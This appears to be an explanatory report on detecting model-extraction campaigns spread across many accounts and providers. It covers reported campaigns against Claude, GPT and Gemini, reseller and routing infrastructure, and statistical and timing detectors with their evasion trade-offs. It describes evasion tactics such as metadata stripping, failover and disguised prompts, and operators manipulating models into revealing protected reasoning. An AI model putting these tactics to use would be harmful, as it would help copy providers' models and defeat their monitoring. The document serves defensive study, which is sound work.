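# Detecting model extraction campaigns that span many accounts and AI providers without exposing user data

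## What is a distributed extraction campaign, and what has been observed?

Model extraction means copying an AI model's abilities through its public interface without the owner's permission. The operator asks the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies that sell access to models limit how much each account can use and ban accounts that break their terms, so an operator who wants answers in bulk uses many accounts, sometimes thousands, and often at several companies at once. A campaign is activity across many accounts by one operator, or several acting together, with a single aim.

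Campaigns are hard to detect because they are spread across many accounts and companies. Each company has records of only its own traffic, and a small part of a campaign looks much like ordinary use. Companies could pool their records, but those records also contain the conversations and payment details of millions of people uninvolved in any campaign, and privacy law and customer contracts limit who may see them. Some other harmful projects are hard to detect for similar reasons, because their operators split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests and send them from separate accounts.

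### How customers reach a model

The leading commercial models run in data centres, and customers never receive a copy. Customers send text, called a prompt, and get text back. People mostly do this in a chat window, while software uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another. One prompt and its answer make an exchange. Companies measure the length of exchanges, and bill for them, in tokens, which are fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word on average.

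To send prompts at any volume, a customer needs an account. Opening one takes an email address and usually a payment card, and an API customer also gets a secret key that goes out with every request. The company at the other end can therefore observe quite a lot. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, sorts the evidence into four groups:

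- the prompts themselves, and what the model returns;
- the identity behind them, such as the key, email address, card and age of the account;
- the network they come from, chiefly the IP address (the numerical address of the sending connection);
- behaviour over time, such as volume, or one template turning up in many accounts.

A provider is any company through which customers can query a model, whether or not that company built the model. Anthropic builds Claude and sells access to it, but customers can also query Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Those requests go to Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them.

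### When distillation becomes extraction

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's skill with far less computing power than it took to train the teacher, so developers use the technique routinely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes firms compressing their own large models into small ones that run on a customer's device. CNAS adds that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions.

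Developers of student models use a teacher in several ways. The simplest is to collect questions and answers for the student to imitate. Developers place more value on the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, and many US companies hide it from users for this reason. The teacher can also score the student's attempts at problems, and those scores become the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. CNAS also lists data cleaning, in which the teacher removes duplicates and mistakes from a training set. The student doesn't copy the teacher's text in grading or cleaning, so a campaign may not look like someone collecting model answers.

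Distillation is extraction when the model's owner has not agreed to it. Training on an openly licensed model's outputs is fine if the licence allows it, but training on a commercial model's outputs against its terms of use is extraction. Companies and US agencies usually call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, for copying on behalf of a foreign adversary, which excludes a California firm that extracts a rival's model for its own use.

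A prompt does not show whether its intended use is permitted. A university group using a strong model to grade fifty thousand exam answers sends much the same traffic as a laboratory using one to build a reward signal for a competing product. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method in its brief also has benign uses. Evidence of extraction therefore has to come from the volume and repetition of requests, or from who is sending them.

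### The routes into a model

The most direct route is to open an account with the developer under false details. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude has to disguise where it is. Operators of fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Flat-rate subscriptions are also attractive because heavy use makes each answer cheap. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI), the accused firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of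 developers.

Cloud platforms give operators a second way to reach a model. The cloud company sees all the traffic on its own service, while the developer sees little of it. AWS promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer, which businesses with confidential data have good reason to want. But when an operator divides a campaign between Anthropic's own interface and Amazon's, the evidence is split between the two companies, and Amazon has promised not to show Anthropic its part. A cloud company also doesn't lose much if a rival copies one of the models it hosts. CNAS observes that the big platforms serve open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as well, three of the firms accused of extraction.

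Aggregators such as OpenRouter give software developers a single connection to models from many companies and send each request to whichever suits it best on price or performance. This ordinary commercial service spreads a customer's requests across hosts. The aggregator may also present its own credentials and network address to a model's host, which then cannot tell one end user from another. The aggregator still knows who its customers are, but a campaign operator can avoid this by running free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines. No outside company then has a record linking the requests to their sender.

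The least transparent route is through access resellers, which sell model access through accounts they control. US agencies call the grey-market kind "transfer stations". CNAS describes a mature trade in which open-source software manages the keys and billing, rented servers, many in Hong Kong and Singapore, relay the traffic, and storefronts on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu sell the access. The leading reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales there. CloseAI, one of the larger services, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

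Most requests to such a service have nothing to do with extraction. Its customers include programmers in China who want help with code or a translation and cannot buy access legally. Their requests go through the same accounts as a campaign's requests, which makes the campaign harder to pick out. A provider that discovers a reseller's accounts still doesn't know which customers are training a model. Resellers can also serve other abuses. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. People used the credentials to make sexual deepfakes of real people. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

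Operators mix these routes and switch between them. The US agencies describe automatic failover, in which software moves requests to another route as soon as a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, some of the accused firms built central routing systems that stripped identifying metadata from requests and chose routes by price.

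### The documented campaigns

Three companies publicly reported attempts to extract their models in February 2026. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the chain of thought of its Gemini models. It did not name a culprit and, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, referred only to companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. In a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February, covered in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. Just Security adds that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

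The fullest disclosure came from Anthropic on 23 February. It described three campaigns, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges between them. The three differed enormously in size:

- MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total, and concentrated on agentic coding, where the model carries out programming tasks over many steps, and on the use of software tools.
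- Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts of different types. It wanted coding, data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later turned to reconstructing Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000, less than one per cent. Its prompts had Claude write out reasoning, grade answers against a rubric and rephrase politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass Chinese censorship.

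Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic also described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did not say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000. Because the network also served those customers, its size reflects the reseller's business more than any one campaign. Just Security writes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, so bans did little to shrink such networks.

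On 8 September 2026 the US government backed the accusations in an advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, numbered AA26-251A according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and state that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say that Moonshot, for instance, took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that StepFun drew on five or more versions of GPT-5 and several Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026.

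The advisory's main contribution to joint detection is its account of activity across several providers. Anthropic could describe only what reached Claude and what its partners told it. The agencies list models from four competing developers as sources for DeepSeek alone, and they write that the companies deliberately spread their operations over providers and pathways to avoid detection at any single point. They advise developers to share intelligence and to alter the answers they give suspected operators, among other measures.

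OpenAI's second disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, followed on 30 September. In it, the company reported that operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal working that it withholds from users, without breaching its encryption or any database. Johnson (2026) gives the chronology in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Low-level activity began on 1 July and grew. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the extraction pattern. By 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

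The July figures work out to an average of four prompts per user over two days. Anthropic's totals give an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, over a longer period that the company did not specify. These averages can hide wide variation between accounts, and the two operations had different aims. Still, many people send a chatbot more than four prompts in a single morning, so a limit on volume per account would not have caught use at that rate. The users stood out because so many of them were doing the same unusual thing.

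OpenAI has since made that method much harder, and it published its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, its September model, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). An operator can still collect ordinary final answers without any trick.

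### What the campaigns left behind

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata (the technical information sent with a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means dividing work evenly among machines or accounts so that none of them hits a limit. It used metadata to trace those accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and in the Moonshot case it matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

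The prompts also left a trace. Anthropic gives an example, approximated from real prompts, that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning. One such prompt would look ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The table shows which of these traces a second provider could have seen in its own records. The right-hand column is an inference from how each route works, because none of the companies has published a comparison.

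| Trace | Where it appeared | Could another provider have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods, similar registration details | DeepSeek's accounts (Anthropic); fraudulent accounts generally (SecureWorld, from the advisory) | Yes, if the operator used the same cards or addresses there. A reseller or aggregator puts its own details in their place. |
| IP addresses and shared infrastructure | All three campaigns that Anthropic described | Often, because resellers relay requests for several companies' models through the same servers. Legitimate customers may use those servers too. |
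| Metadata pointing to named staff | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Yes, on direct accounts where the operator was equally careless. Routing software can strip it out. |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek | In part. Each provider sees the rhythm of its own share, and a rhythm common to both shows only when somebody compares the two. |
| Repeated prompt templates | All three campaigns that Anthropic described | Yes, wherever the operator sent the same template. No intermediary can hide the prompt from the company that runs the model. |
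| Switch to a new model within 24 hours | MiniMax | Hardly. A competitor might at most notice a drop in traffic on the same day. |
| An unusual extraction method | The July campaign against OpenAI | Yes, if the operators tried it elsewhere. OpenAI told CyberScoop that other companies' models had the same weakness. |

Payment and network traces are the easiest to compare because a card or an address either matches or doesn't, but resellers are in business to replace them. The prompt remains whichever route a request takes. CNAS points out that transfer stations can swap the identity, relay the connection and hide the behaviour in other people's traffic, but the request must still reach the model in readable form. However, the prompt is also the most private part of the record, and on a cloud platform the cloud company holds it.

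There is some evidence that providers can identify a shared campaign by comparing what they observe. Anthropic writes that "in some cases" industry partners corroborated its attributions, having observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It does not name the partners, or say which of the three campaigns they recognised or what information the companies exchanged. It is not public whether they shared any innocent customers' details or, if so, how many customers were affected.

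### Who says so, and how sure are they?

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from American AI companies and the US government. The companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The reported traffic is still probably real, because three companies with separate systems have reported similar activity, and Anthropic's counts are specific enough that inventing them would be reckless. But outsiders cannot check the account records, so they have to rely on Anthropic's stated confidence in its attributions.

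The government's advisory provides limited independent support for the companies' claims. According to SecureWorld, it relies in places on the companies' own disclosures, including those about reseller networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. SecureWorld also notes that the advisory's reference to likely Chinese government awareness is an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction.

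NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later revisions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI gives that model away under a permissive licence, and the Frontier Model Forum would class distillation under such a licence as authorised.

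OpenAI was more cautious than the agencies about its July case. It tied a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it did not know whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users are an upper figure for the campaign. Several operators may have picked up the same method independently, and some users may have been experimenting, since outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. OpenAI also showed less of its evidence than Anthropic had. Johnson notes that the company's post gives no technical grounds for naming Moonshot, and that OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons".

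China's government has rejected the charges. After the White House published a memo in April 2026 about "industrial-scale" campaigns, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory a day after it appeared. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. The ministry is right about the technique, which the US agencies themselves call legitimate and useful, but this does not address the false accounts. CyberScoop asked Moonshot, one of the accused companies, for comment on the July campaign, but Johnson's article includes no reply.

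Metadata that correctly links accounts to a laboratory's staff shows that they used the model, but not that they were collecting training data, because people at AI companies use rival models for many purposes. The US agencies report, for example, that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its internal software work. That breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions, but it is a different activity from collecting training data. A provider that only wants to stop a campaign needs to know only that the accounts belong together and that their use breaks its terms. It can ban them without learning which company is behind them.

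Accounts differ on how much the copying achieved. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, while Anthropic writes more cautiously that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. CNAS agrees that the gains are probably large, reasoning partly that well-run firms would not go to such trouble for nothing, and cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". But it also says that nobody can measure the effect. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the extracted data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need inputs that no outsider has. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Learning from extracted answers would produce this pattern, but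 so would focusing limited computing power on commercially useful skills.

The volumes give a rough sense of scale, but they support different conclusions for different companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good solutions. A third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 set, though CNAS describes it as larger "by orders of magnitude". The campaigns also differed greatly in size. At Lambert's average length per exchange, MiniMax collected between 120 and 325 billion tokens from Claude, which is a very large training set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8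 billion tokens, less than the R1 set, though it may also have collected data from other companies' models.

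## What can one provider detect in its own traffic?

Researchers first tried to catch extraction by judging each account separately. *PRADA* (2018), by Mika Juuti and three colleagues, introduced a detector for services that classify images. The detector measures the distance from each new query to the same account's nearest earlier query. For an ordinary user, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and a program that picks its queries to map the model's behaviour distorts that curve.

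PRADA's original rule works poorly on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied it to language-model queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

A better test for text would still lose power if an operator spread the queries across many accounts. If each query is only slightly unusual, the evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries it sends. Suppose 10,000 queries from one account put it ten standard deviations from normal. Splitting them evenly across 100 accounts would put each account only one standard deviation away, and about one innocent account in six is at least that far out by chance.

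*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured this loss by adding simulated campaigns to real chatbot traffic. Each campaign used 50 accounts, each about as busy as a typical user. Tests of single accounts caught at most 1% of the campaigns, while a test that looked for groups of accounts caught up to 93%.

Volume limits on single accounts still catch operators who are in a hurry. Khilar cites the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, which made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through some 3,500 accounts, or several hundred a day from each. But a reseller network in the same Anthropic report forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. That rate is too low for a volume limit to catch, as it was in the July campaign against OpenAI.

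### Testing a whole window of traffic

A provider can also test the mix of questions rather than the accounts. It checks whether a window of traffic, meaning a batch of queries from one customer, a group of customers or the whole service, differs from ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues do this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same source.

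First, a small language model called an encoder turns each query into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that queries about similar things get similar vectors. The provider then averages the vectors in the window, does the same for a sample of past ordinary traffic, and measures the distance between the two averages.

A plain average loses information, because a window split between two distant subjects can have the same average as a window about something in between. MMD gets round this with a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two queries. Liu and colleagues use a kernel that gives 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In effect it converts each vector into a much longer one before the averaging, so that differences in spread count too. For a window X and a reference sample Y, the squared distance is:

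MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two averages each cover pairs of different queries within a single sample. The third covers every pair made of one query from the window and one from the reference sample.

In a small example, each sample contains two queries. The two reference queries are on unrelated subjects and have a similarity of 0.3, while the two in the window are nearly identical maths problems with a similarity of 0.9. The four similarities between the samples average 0.2, so MMD² is 0.3 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the window had contained ordinary queries, all three averages would have been about 0.3, and MMD² would have been about 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

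The signal weakens quickly when other customers' queries are in the same window. If a campaign supplies a fraction ρ of the queries, the distance between the averages falls to ρ times its full value and MMD² to ρ² times. At a 5% share, the example's MMD² of 0.8 becomes 0.002. Larger windows help because they reduce random noise. In one set of tests at a 5% share, Liu and colleagues detected 1.2% of campaigns with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

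The provider also needs a threshold, and it usually has no labelled attacks to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore used only ordinary traffic. They drew two samples of past ordinary queries, computed MMD² between them, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. A new window is suspicious if its score, averaged over 20 reference samples, exceeds that threshold. The rule flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows rather than the 5% that the percentile would suggest, probably because averaging smooths out the extremes that single comparisons produce.

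The main experiment used fourteen pairs, each with one source of extraction queries and one source of normal queries. The extraction queries came from four published attacks and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. Every window held 1,500 queries. The table compares MMD with PRADA, adapted to the same windows, and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the average of normal queries, relative to how much normal queries vary.

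| Campaign's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% detected | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| Average of the five shares | 90.5% | 88.9% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary windows flagged | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |

Mahalanobis distance did better than MMD at the lowest share of campaign traffic, but it flagged one ordinary window in seven, which would give a security team at any large provider more false alarms than it could review. MMD's 90.5% average depends on the five shares that Liu and colleagues chose, and its detection rate was 100% at three of them. A provider should expect a much lower rate when campaign traffic makes up less than 5% of a window.

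The set-up was partly realistic, because the detector needed no examples of attacks and the mixed windows imitated a campaign hidden among other customers. The ordinary traffic was less realistic. Most of it came from academic datasets such as film reviews and news articles, and the ordinary test windows came from the same dataset as the reference sample, whereas real customers' interests change from week to week. When Khilar ran the MMD test on successive weeks of real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the false alarm rate was 11.6%.

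The reference traffic must also be free of extraction queries. Liu and colleagues mixed some into it and recalibrated the detector. With 1% contamination, detection of windows with 5% extraction queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, it fell to 0.3% because the reference now had the same mixture as those windows, and the detector also flagged 62.7% of clean windows.

Liu and colleagues tested choosing queries to keep the MMD score low in only one setting, a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. At the 5% share, this lowered detection from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% or more, MMD still detected every campaign.

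A flagged window means that the traffic contains something unusual. If the window covers many customers, the provider still has to work out which accounts are responsible.

### Linking accounts that share machinery

When resellers have replaced the payment and network details that would link accounts, a provider can look for accounts that behave as if one program were running them. SynchroTrap (Cao et al., 2014) groups social-network accounts that repeatedly act at about the same times. FDINet (Yao et al., 2023), a defense designed for model extraction, includes a test for whether two clients are colluding.

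Testing pairs of accounts becomes less useful as a campaign uses more accounts. Khilar shows that when an operator divides a fixed set of queries at random over K accounts, the correlation between any two accounts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. The pattern remains across the whole group, so a detector for large campaigns has to examine many accounts at once.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) fingerprints dispatchers using timing alone. A dispatcher is the part of a campaign operator's software that chooses which account's key to use for the next request. The provider records when each request arrives and when its answer finishes, and doesn't need to read the prompt.

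In most such software, each worker process waits for the full answer to one request before sending the next, and the method relies on this. If eight workers share forty keys, at most eight keys can be busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon becomes busy. The number of busy keys therefore stays much steadier than it would if forty unrelated people were using them.

Khilar measures this with an occupancy ratio, R, which is the variance (amount of fluctuation) of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the variances for the separate keys. Unrelated keys give an R of about 1, because the variances of independent counts add up. If each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and picks keys at random, R is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. In a live test with six workers and forty keys, R was 0.10, compared with 1.11 for forty simulated people. Dispatchers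 that take keys in a fixed order leave additional patterns, which separate tests detect.

Khilar then used three one-hour samples from Chutes, a public platform that runs open models, totalling about 2.2 million requests. Since nobody knows which Chutes accounts belong to campaigns, Khilar added eleven simulated groups of accounts to each hour. The classifier labelled ten of the eleven groups as expected in all three hours, but Khilar had specified which accounts it should examine together. When it had to search all the accounts for a simulated group that took turns in a fixed order, it failed in all three hours.

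Timing worked much better when the provider already knew part of the group. Given a fifth of the group's accounts, Khilar ranked all the others by how well their activity fitted with the known accounts' activity. After 20 minutes of traffic, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 94% to 100% of the time for four kinds of dispatcher, but results were worse for some other kinds. In an earlier laboratory run with 703 keys, only 29% of the keys shortlisted for one group were correct. A provider could therefore start with accounts already identified from their prompts and use timing to find candidates for the rest.

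Timing does not reveal what the accounts are for. One test group imitated a legitimate company that spread a job over ten of its own keys, and it got the same label as a campaign. The search of the Chutes data also found 46 real accounts that each completed 183 to 191 requests in an hour, nearly all to one model. Counts this similar almost certainly come from a shared program. It is unknown whether anyone was breaking a rule, and the arrangement may be proper on an open platform.

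A provider can strengthen the evidence by running an experiment. Khilar held back the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. When a worker receives a delayed answer on one account and sends its next request through another, that request also arrives late. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the same effect. The experiment clearly linked several of the test groups and delayed answers by an average of 76 milliseconds. An operator could defeat this method, but each worker would lose about a quarter of its speed.

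Avoiding the other timing tests can slow an operator down more, depending on the provider's limits. When each key had a tight quota and the operator could run only a few workers at once, the best evasion kept 55% to 61% of normal throughput. Under loose quotas, evasion barely reduced throughput. Some extraction traffic is also statistically identical to an honest customer's batch job, so no timing test can separate the two. Limits on simultaneous use are therefore worth having even if they catch nobody, because they slow down operators who avoid the tests.

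### When only the questions are left

Khilar's October study of query monitoring assumes that every attempt to link the accounts has failed. The provider still has every query the accounts sent, and it wants to know whether some group of them is following a shared plan.

Campaigns are difficult to detect because ordinary customers also send similar requests at the same time. Students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

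If honest accounts sometimes behave exactly like a campaign, the permitted false-alarm rate limits how often any detector can catch it. Suppose such a group of honest accounts appears in one week out of ten, and the provider allows false alarms in 1% of campaign-free weeks. A detector can't distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the honest group, so it fires equally often in both. If it fired in more than 10% of these weeks, the honest group alone would push false alarms above 1%, so no detector can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. In general, the maximum detection rate is the permitted false-alarm rate divided by the probability that such a group appears.

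Even a small difference between the campaign and honest groups helps the provider detect the campaign, but detection may take many weeks. The expected number of weeks is about ln(1/α)/D, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and D measures the evidence an average week supplies. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, detection takes roughly nine weeks. If the campaign disguises its traffic well enough to halve D, detection takes about eighteen.

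Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about one million user messages from 56 weeks, then ran a single final test on 17 later weeks with every setting fixed in advance. In most tests, 50 campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week.

The most robust detector works in four steps:

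1. It summarises the subjects of each account's queries as a vector.
2. It subtracts what the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic would predict, which leaves that account's deviation from normal.
3. It looks for accounts whose deviations point in the same direction, whatever their size.
4. It scores the most coherent group against the groups it found in past weeks.

The third step makes the detector harder to evade, because mixing campaign queries with other traffic shrinks an account's deviation but doesn't change its direction.

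In the 17 final weeks, this detector caught every undisguised campaign built from a public set of maths problems. It caught 50% to 57% of partly disguised campaigns, and 96% when it was run on all the accounts active each week. The two related detectors Khilar tested alongside it caught none of the partly disguised campaigns. The false-alarm rate in the main test was 1.9%, against a target of 1%.

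Those results flatter the method, because the campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in the main tests. Fifty accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. Khilar studied smaller shares by pooling accounts from different weeks, with an "oracle" threshold chosen by looking at the campaign-free test data, which a working provider couldn't do. As the campaign's share of accounts fell, so did the detection rate of a simpler version of the detector:

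| Campaign's share of accounts | Campaigns detected |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0% |

When the campaign made up 0.5% of accounts, the detector failed because it picked the wrong accounts. The true set of campaign accounts scored above the threshold at every population size. A more elaborate version, which examined up to 20 candidate groups, found 93% to 100% of undisguised campaigns down to the 0.5% share, but it also relied on oracle thresholds. With thresholds a provider could actually set, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%. Khilar concludes that no detector in the study was usable when the campaign made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

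The detectors also depend on clean past traffic. When the weeks used for calibration already contained campaign activity, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates of the two related detectors fell to nearly zero. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old reference traffic and checking thresholds for drift.

The detector also responds to a shared change of subject, whatever the reason. When Khilar simulated honest customers running a standard maths test from ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm every time. An alarm therefore justifies a human review of the accounts but is a poor basis for an automatic ban.

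Combining questions with account links looks more promising. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar found 96% to 100% of the full set by adding accounts whose questions deviated in the same direction. This again used oracle thresholds, and it assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Still, as with the timing results, finding the rest of a partly known group was far easier than finding a group without any known accounts.

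### The price of evasion

A campaign that escapes detection gains little if its data are useless, so Khilar trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each type of campaign. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The table compares the model's improvement with the best detector's success rate.

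| Campaign | Weeks in which the best detector caught it | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Partly disguised | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Most effective covert campaign | about 0% | 4.4 points |
| Hardest to detect in theory | 4% | 2.2 points |

The campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the undisguised campaign's gain. Few questions were both useful for training and typical of real users, so these campaigns had less material to train on. An operator could recover some of the lost gain by collecting more answers, but that takes more accounts or more time.

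These figures are rough because they come from one very small model, one subject and two training runs per campaign, with ready-made answers in place of a live commercial model. The covert gains amount to 4 to 18 extra correct answers out of 400.

Disguising the prompts also did no harm when the student model already had most of the skill. A different small model gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths prompts, mainly by learning the expected answer format, and disguised prompts worked as well as undisguised ones. The companies accused of extraction already have capable models. If they mostly want a better style of reasoning or answering, they may lose much less from evasion than Khilar's 42%.

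Resellers are even harder to detect because their customers keep supplying them with real questions to use as prompts. If a reseller's accounts have the same mix of questions as other users, the mathematical limit applies and a provider cannot detect them from the questions alone. Khilar did not simulate a reseller, and real ones might differ from other users in ways that help a provider, for instance by mixing several people's conversations in one account.

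### What Anthropic does in practice

Anthropic has put more of its recent effort into protecting Claude's reasoning, which distillers want most. Its 12 October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so the harvest of ordinary answers may have fallen by less.

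*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three layers of defence at Anthropic. First, the company has restricted access to its models' reasoning. For example, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history that its newer models work from. Second, a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests) blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Third, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

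Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. 许 gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks requests, whereas Khilar attributes the same figure to the system that bans accounts. The difference matters to customers because an error rate of 0.1% per request would wrongly block, on average, one in every thousand requests from an honest account, while the same rate per account would wrongly ban one honest customer in a thousand.

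Protecting the reasoning removes only part of what an operator can gain. In Anthropic's evaluation, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The second score is still strong, but without the student's score before training, nobody can tell how much of it came from training on Claude's summaries.

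Anthropic says its defences cost it meaningful revenue, because it refused trillions of tokens' worth of traffic from paying distillers. It also told customers that some would have to update their software. The company urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. Some of the drop in extraction from Claude may already be due to such switching, which Anthropic could not see in its own traffic.

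## Can harmful projects split across accounts be detected in the same way?

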